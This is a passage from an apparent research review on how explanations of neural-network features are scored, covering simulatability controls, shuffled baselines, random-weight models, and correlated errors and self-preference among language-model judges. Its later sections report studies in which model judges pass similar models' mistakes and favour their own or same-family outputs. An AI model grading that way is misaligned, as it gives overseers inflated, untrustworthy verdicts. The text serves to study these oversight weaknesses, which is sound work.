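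The outcome is different when the grader can solve the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked four open language models to predict the decisions of text classifiers, such as those that sorted biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. They chose the test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A language model that always gave the correct label would therefore match the classifier half the time and score 0.5.

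Simulators that received only a task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even if such a simulator matched the classifier on every item the classifier got right, it would also have to match 40% of the classifier's mistakes to reach 0.7. Presumably some texts mislead the simulator and the classifier in the same way.

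The problem is clearer with the film reviews, where the simulators judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting what the classifier would do. Given only the class names, all four gave the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier on only about half the reviews. Explicitly telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's decisions, even those they disagreed with, generally made scores worse across the datasets.

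Explanations made little difference to the simulators' predictions. Any two versions of the prompt, with or without explanations, led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time. For three of the four simulators, the most helpful kind of explanation typically improved performance by one to three percentage points. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly did worse with explanations than without.

In one comparison from the biographies, the content of the explanations mattered little. For the class "dentist", one method produced a concept described by "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", which counted in favour of the label, while another produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", which counted against it. On the set that contained this class, explanations from the two methods led to the same average score, 0.712. The gains were clearest when the task was to tell apart emotions such as anger and annoyance,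 where guessing is harder. Poché and colleagues do not claim that the simulators never used the explanations. Their largest simulator had fewer than 15 billion parameters, so stronger models might behave differently.

One remedy, which Poché proposed in earlier work, is to hide the class names. The simulator then has to choose between "Class_0" and "Class_1" and can't rely on what it knows about dentists. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing which name belongs to which number.

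To show this, Poché and colleagues made up an explanation that only reveals the name of the class. For a decision in favour of Class_0, for example, it gives the reason as "surgeon". When the class names were visible, this explanation scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation. When they were hidden, it scored highest, 0.022 above the best real method and 0.138 above no explanation. Removing the names from the explanations would not be enough, since "D.D.S." and "teeth" identify the dentist just as well.

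*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published after ALMANACS, reports better results for explanations. The test items were close variants of the question that the model had explained, such as the same patient with a different age. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

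Explanations by the model Qwen 3 32B raised the accuracy of predictions about its answers from 71.2% to 81.4%. Calculated from unrounded figures, the increase was 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, a normalised gain of 35.6%. Across 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

Most of this gain remained when the researchers substituted explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer. It fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma, so not all of it should be attributed to what the models revealed about themselves. One possible reason is that any sensible explanation makes predictors less likely to expect a change of answer that doesn't happen. Without an explanation, they made this error in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer had stayed the same. An explanation reduced that to between 12% and 20%.

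Style seems to matter less than content. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth found that having a language model rewrite explanations more fluently did not necessarily improve predictions. They also measured gains over predictions made without an explanation, and included a control with random features. Their earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), used a similar before-and-after design with human readers as well as models.

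### Reading a score beside its controls

The table collects Chen's results. The first two rows are balanced accuracies, where guessing gives 0.5, and the others are correlations, where guessing gives about 0.

| Test | Grader | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation | Best rule without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, 500 features | Mostly Gemini and Llama | 0.838 | No data | 0.979 |
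| Detection on Neuronpedia texts, 50 features | Jev | 0.803 | 0.504 | No marks to use |
| OpenAI's 2023 data, 400 neurons | GPT-4 | 0.160 | No data | 0.227 |
| OpenAI's 2023 data, 400 neurons | Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 | 0.227 |
| Natural text, 49 features | Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Natural text, 49 features | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

By Chen's standard, a score counts as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that uses no explanation on the same items, and shuffling lowers it to that rule's level or below. Both results on natural text meet this standard. Jev's result on the 2023 data does not, because its score of 0.197 is below the rule's 0.227.

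This seems too strict. Shuffling the explanations reduced Jev's score on the 2023 data from 0.197 to 0.017, so nearly all of the score depended on having the right explanation, even though a shortcut scores higher. But 0.197 alone isn't evidence of a good explanation, because the shortcut beats it without using one. The gap between the real and shuffled scores measures how much the explanation contributed, while comparing the total with the baseline shows how good the total is. This row also calls for caution because Jev may have seen OpenAI's published data in training, whereas the activations on natural text were new.

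The stored runs don't show how much of the 0.838 score on Neuronpedia comes from the explanations. The 16 texts where the rule fails suggest that the graders did read the explanations, as does Jev's detection result on similar texts. Running the same graders again with shuffled explanations would show how much the explanations contribute to the score.

Even a large gap between real and shuffled explanations is a weak test, because a shuffled explanation is usually about something unrelated. The label "the word 'stop'" will easily beat one about legal terms, even if the feature fires only when "stop" follows a negation. A near miss is a harder control. For example, correct descriptions only narrowly beat descriptions with a few falsified claims. When class names are hidden, the empty explanation "surgeon" would probably pass both of Chen's checks, because it beats having no explanation and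 would stop working if shuffled. Only comparison with a deliberately uninformative explanation of the same class would show that it is empty.

Some questions about a model's activations can be answered without seeing the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines methods in which a second model receives a subject model's activations and answers questions about them, such as which currency belongs to the country in the text. When the second model was given only the text, it was right 64% of the time with Llama 3, the same as the better of two activation-reading methods, and 68% of the time with Ministral, compared with 61%. A high score on those questions is therefore no evidence that a method has found anything inside the subject model.

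The features themselves need a control too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports interpretability scores of 0.90 for trained autoencoders and 0.87 for random baselines. An explanation can describe exactly when a feature fires, and pass every check on its score, even if the subject model does not use the feature.

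## Which errors do the explainer and the grader both miss?

A grader can pass a false explanation even if it relies on that explanation for every prediction, because the test texts may contain nothing that contradicts it. The explainer usually works from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and such texts are usually overrepresented in the test too. An error caused by this choice of texts can therefore go undetected even if the explainer and the grader have nothing else in common.

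*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) includes a feature from the language model Pythia-6.9B that shows how this could happen. According to its explanation, the feature responds to the word fragments "intim", as in "intimidate", and "inst", as in "install". All five example texts printed beside the explanation contain "intim". The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, named both fragments, so it was presumably given other texts as well. Given only those five, it would probably have named only "intim".

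Suppose an explanation of a feature mentions "intim" but omits "inst". Suppose also that the feature's activation is 10 on "intim" and 2 on "inst", and that each fragment appears in one text in a thousand. A 2023-style test uses the five texts with the strongest activations, which all contain "intim", and five random texts. The chance that at least one random text contains "inst" is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the incomplete explanation should score as well as the complete one.

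Including weaker activations helps, but perhaps not by much. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examines a language model designed to have few neurons active at once. GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron from the contexts that activate it most strongly, then uses the description to sort 20 new texts, 10 active and 10 silent. Texts with stronger activations are more likely to be chosen for the active group. With the numbers above, about 8.3 of the 10 active texts would contain "intim" and 1.7 would contain "inst". A grader given an explanation that mentioned only "intim" would sort about 18.3 of the 20 correctly, a score of 0.92. That is higher than the average of 0.866 for the paper's main model, even though the explanation misses half of the texts on which the feature fires. If all active texts were equally likely to be chosen, the same grader would score 0.75.

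A grader from another developer would get the same result, since it would read the same 20 texts and apply the same incomplete explanation.

Explanations that are too broad go undetected in a similar way. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about "2001", but random texts rarely contain "2001", so the explanation will probably get a perfect score.

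### What the high scores of 2023 concealed

Huang and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations. They counted about 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose explanations scored at least 0.8, somewhat more than OpenAI had reported, and sampled 300 of them.

To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a sentence. If the explanation was correct, the neuron should have fired on all of them. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire, then had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fitted the explanation.

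Precision was 0.64, and the explanations covered half of the texts on which the neurons fired. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The explanations were still informative. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and coverage and is 1 for a perfect explanation, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons.

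OpenAI's scores did not predict which explanations would do badly. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1, although a weak correlation is less surprising when every score in the sample is between 0.8 and 1.

The false negatives may overstate the problem, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that such explanations accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The false positives are harder to explain away, because the text contained the named concept and the neuron did not respond.

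GPT-4 had written and simulated the explanations, and GPT-3.5 comes from the same model family, but the test still exposed errors in the explanations. It used different texts and checked the explanations against the neurons' real activations. This suggests that the earlier choice of texts hid many of the errors, though the experiment did not compare model families.

When Huang and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's test sentences by hand, they found more than 95% valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling. Language models receive tokens rather than letters, so GPT-3.5 had trouble identifying words that fitted an explanation about spelling. For those explanations, the researchers used a pattern-matching program instead. Two language models could share a weakness like this even if they were trained on different texts, although newer models may no longer have this one.

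The causal test required no grader. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it had when the model read "2000" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues made such swaps in groups of neurons, on tasks that included converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities. They chose the neurons by their explanations and scores, at random, or by how closely their activations followed the concept.

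On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random ones, though explanations about numbers did better than chance. Neurons chosen by their activations had far more effect on every task, so the explanations failed to identify better neurons. But the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer. Better wording would therefore not fix the whole failure, because some of it comes from treating one neuron as the unit to explain.

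Later work confirmed that scores depend on which texts are used, including for the sparse autoencoder features that have largely replaced neurons. When Cunningham and colleagues rescored their features on random texts alone, the scores fell significantly, though the features still beat the alternatives. They regarded random texts as the true test, provided the sample was large. A feature that fires once in a thousand texts needs a sample of thousands, which is expensive if a language model must grade each text.

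### Damaging an explanation on purpose

A good score should fall when someone makes a correct explanation worse. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores this way on neurons and similar units from image and language models.

One example is a neuron that fires on pictures of pets. The test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" is the right explanation, "dog" is too narrow and "animal" is too broad. Recall, the share of pictures activating the neuron that the explanation covers, is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of covered pictures that activate the neuron, is 1 for both "pet" and "dog". Neither measure alone can identify the right explanation.

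The general tests start from labels that record which items contain the correct concept. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding them to random items, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues count any drop in the score of more than 0.001, a very lenient threshold. A score passes if it drops by that much for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ideal ones.

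The table shows selected results for real neurons. The last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons whose correct explanations were known. It shows how reliably each score ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.

| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are extra | Ranks correct explanations first |
|---|---|---|---|
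| Correlation, all items | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, strongest and random items | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |

The first two rows use the same formula but different items. In the second row, half of the items come from the strongest 0.2% of activations and half are random, much as in OpenAI's test. This change alone makes the best score in the study often fail to detect an explanation twice as broad as it should be. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why explanations with very high scores did so poorly when Huang and colleagues tested them.

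The result for balanced accuracy matters more for current practice, because detection and fuzzing usually report it. Suppose a feature fires on a share *p* of all texts, and its explanation covers those texts and an equal number of others. A grader that applies the explanation perfectly will be right about every firing text and wrong about *p*/(1 − *p*) of the silent ones, so

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}\right) = 1 - \frac{p}{2(1-p)}$$

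If the feature fires on one text in a thousand and half of the texts that the explanation covers don't activate it, the balanced accuracy is still 0.9995, while F1 is 0.67. Detection tests often use equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, but this doesn't help if the non-activating texts are random, because almost none of them will contain the extra concept. They have to include near misses, such as texts that contain "stop" without a negation.

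These tests used correct labels in place of a language model's judgement, so the failures come from the scores and the choice of items, and a flawless grader would miss the same errors. The artificial damage also seems to be a fair stand-in for real mistakes, at least for broad explanations. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories, the results were essentially the same.

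The missing-labels test is less convincing for features with a weak second meaning. It deletes labels at random, so the strongest items lose as many as the weaker ones. An explanation that mentions "intim" but omits "inst" is wrong only about weaker texts. A test built around strong activations can detect the random deletions but miss this omission, so the 87.8% in the table is probably too high for such features.

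Writing new test texts from the explanation has the opposite weakness. Texts generated from the explanation "the fragment 'intim'" would never reveal that the feature also fires on "inst". Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based only on generated texts favour explanations that are too narrow. Huang and colleagues avoided this by also searching existing text for unexpected activations.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

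A high score may be correct and still lead researchers to a false conclusion about the subject model. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights, which had learned little or nothing from text. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input, while others had random embeddings too. As a control, the team fed the trained models random noise in place of each token's embedding, with different noise each time the same token appeared.

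Llama 3.1 70B wrote and graded explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder. The main measure, a fuzzing score, was the probability that the grader ranked a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Heap and colleagues print individual scores for 16 features of each version, two from each of eight layers. These average 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for each kind of random copy and 0.49 for the control. In the last two of those layers, the trained model averages only 0.71, compared with 0.94 for the random copy that kept its embeddings and 0.87 for the one that did not. These last averages cover four features each, so they are only suggestive. In the smallest models, the trained versions had a clearer advantage.

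The random copies scored well because their features were simple. One fired on the word "vegetables" and scored 0.960, and another fired on the "&" sign and scored 1.000. A feature from the trained model fired on words about funerals and mourning, which is harder to describe exactly, and scored 0.867. Heap and colleagues also used a simple calculation of how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference that the explanation scores did not show. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas, but stayed low in the random copies.

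Researchers can disagree about whether this is a fault in the scores. If a score is meant to show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, a score that random weights can match has failed. But a random network still turns the same token into the same numbers every time, so one of its features can respond to "vegetables", and an explanation that says so deserves a high score. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their experiments with artificial data suggest that random layers preserve the sparse structure of their input and may even sharpen it. The control also supports this reading, because scores fell to chance once words no longer had consistent embeddings.

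The second view seems right about individual explanations. But a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, because neither the explainer nor the grader was asked about that. Still, Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. A separate reason for caution about autoencoders comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who tested them on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

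Some of the explanations that Heap and colleagues print look wrong, however. One feature of a random copy has the explanation "Polite expressions of gratitude" and a score of 0.946, but in all five of its example texts it fires on the letters "cou", in words such as "couple". Another explanation, about the fragment "ol", scored 0.926, but in the example texts the feature fires on the ends of words like "haunted". These features may have several unrelated triggers, and the explainer and the grader may both have worked from texts that showed a different trigger from the printed ones. Both would then have missed a trigger, the same kind of error as with "intim" and "inst". Alternatively, the appendix may contain the wrong texts or explanations.

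### Do people notice more?

Anyone who reads the explanation "Polite expressions of gratitude" beside five texts marked at "cou" can see that it doesn't match them. People are also good at noticing that an explanation is trivial, or that a feature responds to a single word. They can spot an overly broad explanation too, as Leo Gao did with the "don't stop" neuron.

OpenAI and Paulo and colleagues both compared human and automated ratings, but the agreement they found is limited. Even the correlation of 0.69 between fuzzing scores and human ratings accounts for only about half of the variation in the rankings, and it comes from a small sample. *Sparse Transformer* cites this kind of agreement as a reason to trust its own scores.

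A more serious problem is that human raters may miss the same evidence as the model. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, perhaps the most common way to evaluate explanations of neurons is to show people the items that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the explanation fits. They prove that this amounts to measuring recall, the score that never fell when they added extra labels. Raters who see only dogs and cats will agree that "animal" fits the pet neuron, and so will a language model. Their agreement would then be inflated, because the test left out the pictures that could have shown both to be wrong. A researcher who can check how the neuron responds to other animals, such as bears, is better placed to catch the mistake.

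Human graders may also do no better than models when the explanation is vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. A human grader has to guess, just as a model does, and two graders who make the same guess will agree even though the explanation is still ambiguous. Huang and colleagues left out test sentences that were ambiguous in this way.

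Human checks are also fairly uncommon. Feldhus and Kopf's overview of evaluation methods lists seven of its 19 studies under human evaluation. The list is incomplete, since it omits the ratings by Paulo and colleagues, but it suggests that many papers rely on automated scores alone.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, a recent paper from EleutherAI, removes the written explanation and adapts existing tests to assess a feature directly. It compares the results with human evaluations on similar tasks. Without a written explanation, bad wording can't lower the score of a clear feature, and there is no explainer whose mistakes the grader could share. The method can't test whether a particular explanation is true, though, and it will still miss a feature's second meaning if that meaning appears in none of the texts.

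## Do models give too much credit to explanations from similar models?

Well-chosen test texts expose a false explanation only if the grader reads them correctly. A grader that misreads the same texts the explainer misread will pass many of the explainer's mistakes. The number depends on how often each model makes errors and how strongly their errors are correlated.

Suppose an explainer writes a false explanation 20% of the time, and a judge gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of explanations are true and pass, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% are false and pass. So 68% of explanations pass, and 0.04 / 0.68, or 5.9%, of those are false.

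Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.6. With error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the probability that both models err is

$$P(\text{both err}) = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

The probability that both err is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136, and the probability that neither errs is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.136 = 0.736. An explanation passes in either case, so the pass rate is 0.136 + 0.736 = 0.872, or 87.2%. Of the explanations that pass, 0.136 / 0.872, or 15.6%, are false.

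| Of 1,000 explanations | Independent errors | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| True and passed | 640 | 736 |
| True and rejected | 160 | 64 |
| False and passed | 40 | 136 |
| False and rejected | 160 | 64 |

The judge is right 80% of the time in both columns, but in the second column it passes 92% of the true explanations and 68% of the false ones. A pass there multiplies the odds that an explanation is true by only 1.35, compared with 4 when the errors are independent. With a correlation of 1, every explanation would pass, including the 20% that are false, so grading would have no effect.

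The higher pass rate is also misleading on its own. A researcher who sees 87% agreement and assumes that the models are equally accurate and err independently will conclude that each is right about 93% of the time, because 0.93² + 0.07² is about 0.87. Each model is actually right 80% of the time, so the agreement is inflated.

A lenient judge would produce the same figures even if it had nothing in common with the explainer. A judge that approves almost everything makes nearly all its errors by accepting false explanations, which are the explainer's own errors. To attribute the figures to similarity, a researcher has to show that the same judge rejects a larger share of a less similar explainer's mistakes.

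### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that corrects for this, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It uses multiple-choice questions, on which each model gives every option a probability. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer according to its own probabilities, averaged over the set of questions *D*:

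$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and question *x* has $n_x$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{n_x-1}, \qquad \mathrm{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

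The first term of $c_{\text{exp}}$ covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and the maximum is 1. In the example above, with only two possible verdicts, CAPA is (0.872 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.6, the same as the correlation.

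Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard problems in 14 subjects, and had 39 models answer each one twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each of nine judges. The judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

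The correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and its score from that judge averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a more accurate model deserves a higher score and also tends to resemble a capable judge. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations between similarity and score, controlling for accuracy. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models, so similarity accounted for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy left unexplained.

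In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. Larger judges were less prone to this overall. The partial correlation was 0.60 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.42 for the 72B version, whose marks depended more on accuracy. Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that similarity causes higher marks. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which they call an open problem.

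This pattern can arise without favouritism. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking other models. This model, the judge, never saw the others' answers. The key still overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because it counted shared wrong answers as right. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever the judge had erred. The overstatement was often largest for models from the judge's own developer.

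Kim and colleagues also measured how often models make the same errors. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time, but that baseline is probably too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors there. Sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on errors by about two percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five. On a second leaderboard, of 349 models, a shared developer or architecture mattered more than accuracy. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got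 wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

### Are newer models more alike?

More capable models seem to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Average CAPA rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in their data. However, both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models are far more capable.

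Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each model chose the better of two replies in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark where the preferred reply is known. The three were right on 91–93% of the pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right on 66% of the pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.20.

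High accuracy can't fully explain the correlated errors. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, another human-preference dataset, the same three judges were right only 71% of the time, but their errors were correlated at 0.60. Sharing a developer also made little difference. On RewardBench, the average correlation was 0.42 for frontier models from different developers and 0.40 for Gemini models with one another. It was only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones.

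These figures suggest how well different graders might do if the same correlations held between explainers and judges. The table applies the formula from the start of this section and assumes the explainer errs 8% of the time, as the three frontier judges do.

| Judge | Judge's error rate | Correlation with explainer | Explanations passed | False among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 8.0% |
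| Equally accurate and independent | 8% | 0 | 85.3% | 0.8% |
| Another frontier model | 8% | 0.56 | 93.5% | 5.1% |
| Small open model | 34% | 0.07 | 65.2% | 5.5% |

The second frontier model catches about 40% of the false explanations, whereas an independent grader of the same accuracy would catch 92%. The small open model catches 55%, but it also rejects a third of the true ones, so the explanations it passes are no more reliable than those the frontier model passes. Choosing a grader because it differs from the explainer can therefore reduce accuracy enough to cancel the benefit of independence, though a panel can combine both kinds of grader.

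The correlation of 0.56 may be too high, because the benchmark's labels can be wrong. When several judges correctly disagree with a wrong label, they appear to make the same mistake. If 3% of the labels were wrong and judges erred independently on 5% of the pairs, each judge would seem to err on about 7.7% of the pairs, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the average correlation in their set of ten open-weight judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges err on more than a third of the pairs, so a few wrong labels affect their correlation much less than they would for judges that err on 8%.

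A similar doubt applies to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compares language models with Jev, the commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. The paper counts a disagreement with human raters as an error. Language-model judges repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high effort, and errors remained correlated with each vendor's more capable models. The models may have learned the same habits in training, or the raters may have followed unwritten conventions, and the paper's data cannot separate these causes.

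### Do judges prefer their own answers?

The best-known version of this worry is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference correlated with their ability to recognise their own writing. But there is no single correct summary of a news story, and a model that writes better summaries than its rivals should prefer its own, so a high rate of self-preference does not prove bias.

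*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are justified in preferring their own answers, using problems in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming where the right answer can be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without labels showing which model wrote each answer. Models that solved more problems also tended to be better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three subjects. When strong models preferred their own answers, they were mostly justified. In mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5 72B was correct about 97% of the times it chose its own.

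But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in which only one answer is right, and its own is right in 95. If it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five, then 95 of those 99 choices are correct, but it misses 80% of its own errors. For a model that grades its own explanations, that miss rate matters more than the share of those choices that are correct.

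A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior answer to the same question from another model. If $s(x, a, r)$ is the probability that the judge prefers answer *a* to the better answer *r* on question *x*, they calculated

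$$\Delta s(x) = s(x, a_{\text{own}}, r) - s(x, a_{\text{other}}, r)$$

which is positive only if the judge prefers its own bad answers to other models' bad answers. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, but the difference was −7.6 points, so it was even more inclined to choose other models' wrong answers. Gemma 2 9B did show a real preference on a set of open-ended instructions. It gave its own inferior answers a probability of 43.5%, and 22.9 points of that remained after the subtraction.

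Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The paper also reports a figure of 89.6%, but describes it in the introduction as the share of self-preference that comes from uncertainty and in the abstract as the share belonging to results that remained significant, so the count of results is a safer guide. One remedy that Chen, Wei and colleagues proposed was to have the judge reason at length before deciding. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that this helps once the control is in place.

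*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers judged to be of equal quality. Among the 20 models tested, more capable models often did not show less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which answers were equal. People who sorted a deliberately difficult sample agreed with those decisions 79.8% of the time, so some of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal. If the two models share preferences with the judge being tested, the method can't separate those preferences from quality.

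This dispute matters less for circularity than it might seem. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether a judge grades a bad answer more leniently because it wrote the answer itself. A researcher who relies on the judge to catch false explanations needs to know how often it passes them, whatever the reason. If a judge passes its own false explanation because it would pass the same mistake from any model, it has no self-preference, but it has still passed a false explanation. The control may even subtract the errors that matter here, because the other model's wrong answer can contain the same error as the judge's own.

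### Measuring a same-family bonus

Researchers often avoid self-grading by choosing a different model from the same developer, but a judge might favour its whole model family. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested this in *GAUGE* on customer-service agents. They made 25 agents from 14 models by six developers, running most models at two settings. Judges rated the transcripts from 1 to 7. A separate, mostly automatic check recorded whether each agent had completed the customer's task, for example by making the right change in the shop's database.

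A judge's marks alone can't show favouritism. If Claude Opus 4.8 rates Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 does, Opus may just give higher marks in general, and GPT-5.5 did grade about 0.8 points lower overall. If Opus rates Claude agents above other agents, the Claude agents may simply be better. A difference-in-differences calculation controls for both possibilities. The marks below are invented, but they give the same result that Bodhwani and colleagues published.

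| | Claude agents | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark from Opus 4.8 | 5.00 | 3.60 |
| Average mark from GPT-5.5 | 3.65 | 3.00 |
| Difference | 1.35 | 0.60 |

Opus gives higher scores than GPT-5.5 does, by 1.35 points for Claude agents and 0.60 points for other agents. The published bonus is the difference between these two figures, 0.75 points. A second pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, gave a bonus of 0.67 points.

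To see what the calculation assumes, suppose that the mark judge *j* gives to group *k* is the sum of the group's quality $q_k$, the judge's general generosity $h_j$, and any special treatment $b_{jk}$. With *O* for Opus, *G* for GPT-5.5, *C* for Claude agents and *X* for the others, quality and generosity cancel out:

$$D = (b_{OC} - b_{GC}) - (b_{OX} - b_{GX})$$

If the only bias is a bonus Opus gives to Claude agents, *D* is the size of that bonus. But *D* would also be 0.75 if Opus were fair and GPT-5.5 marked Claude agents down by 0.75. *D* would rise too if GPT-5.5 favoured OpenAI's agents, which are in the non-Claude group.

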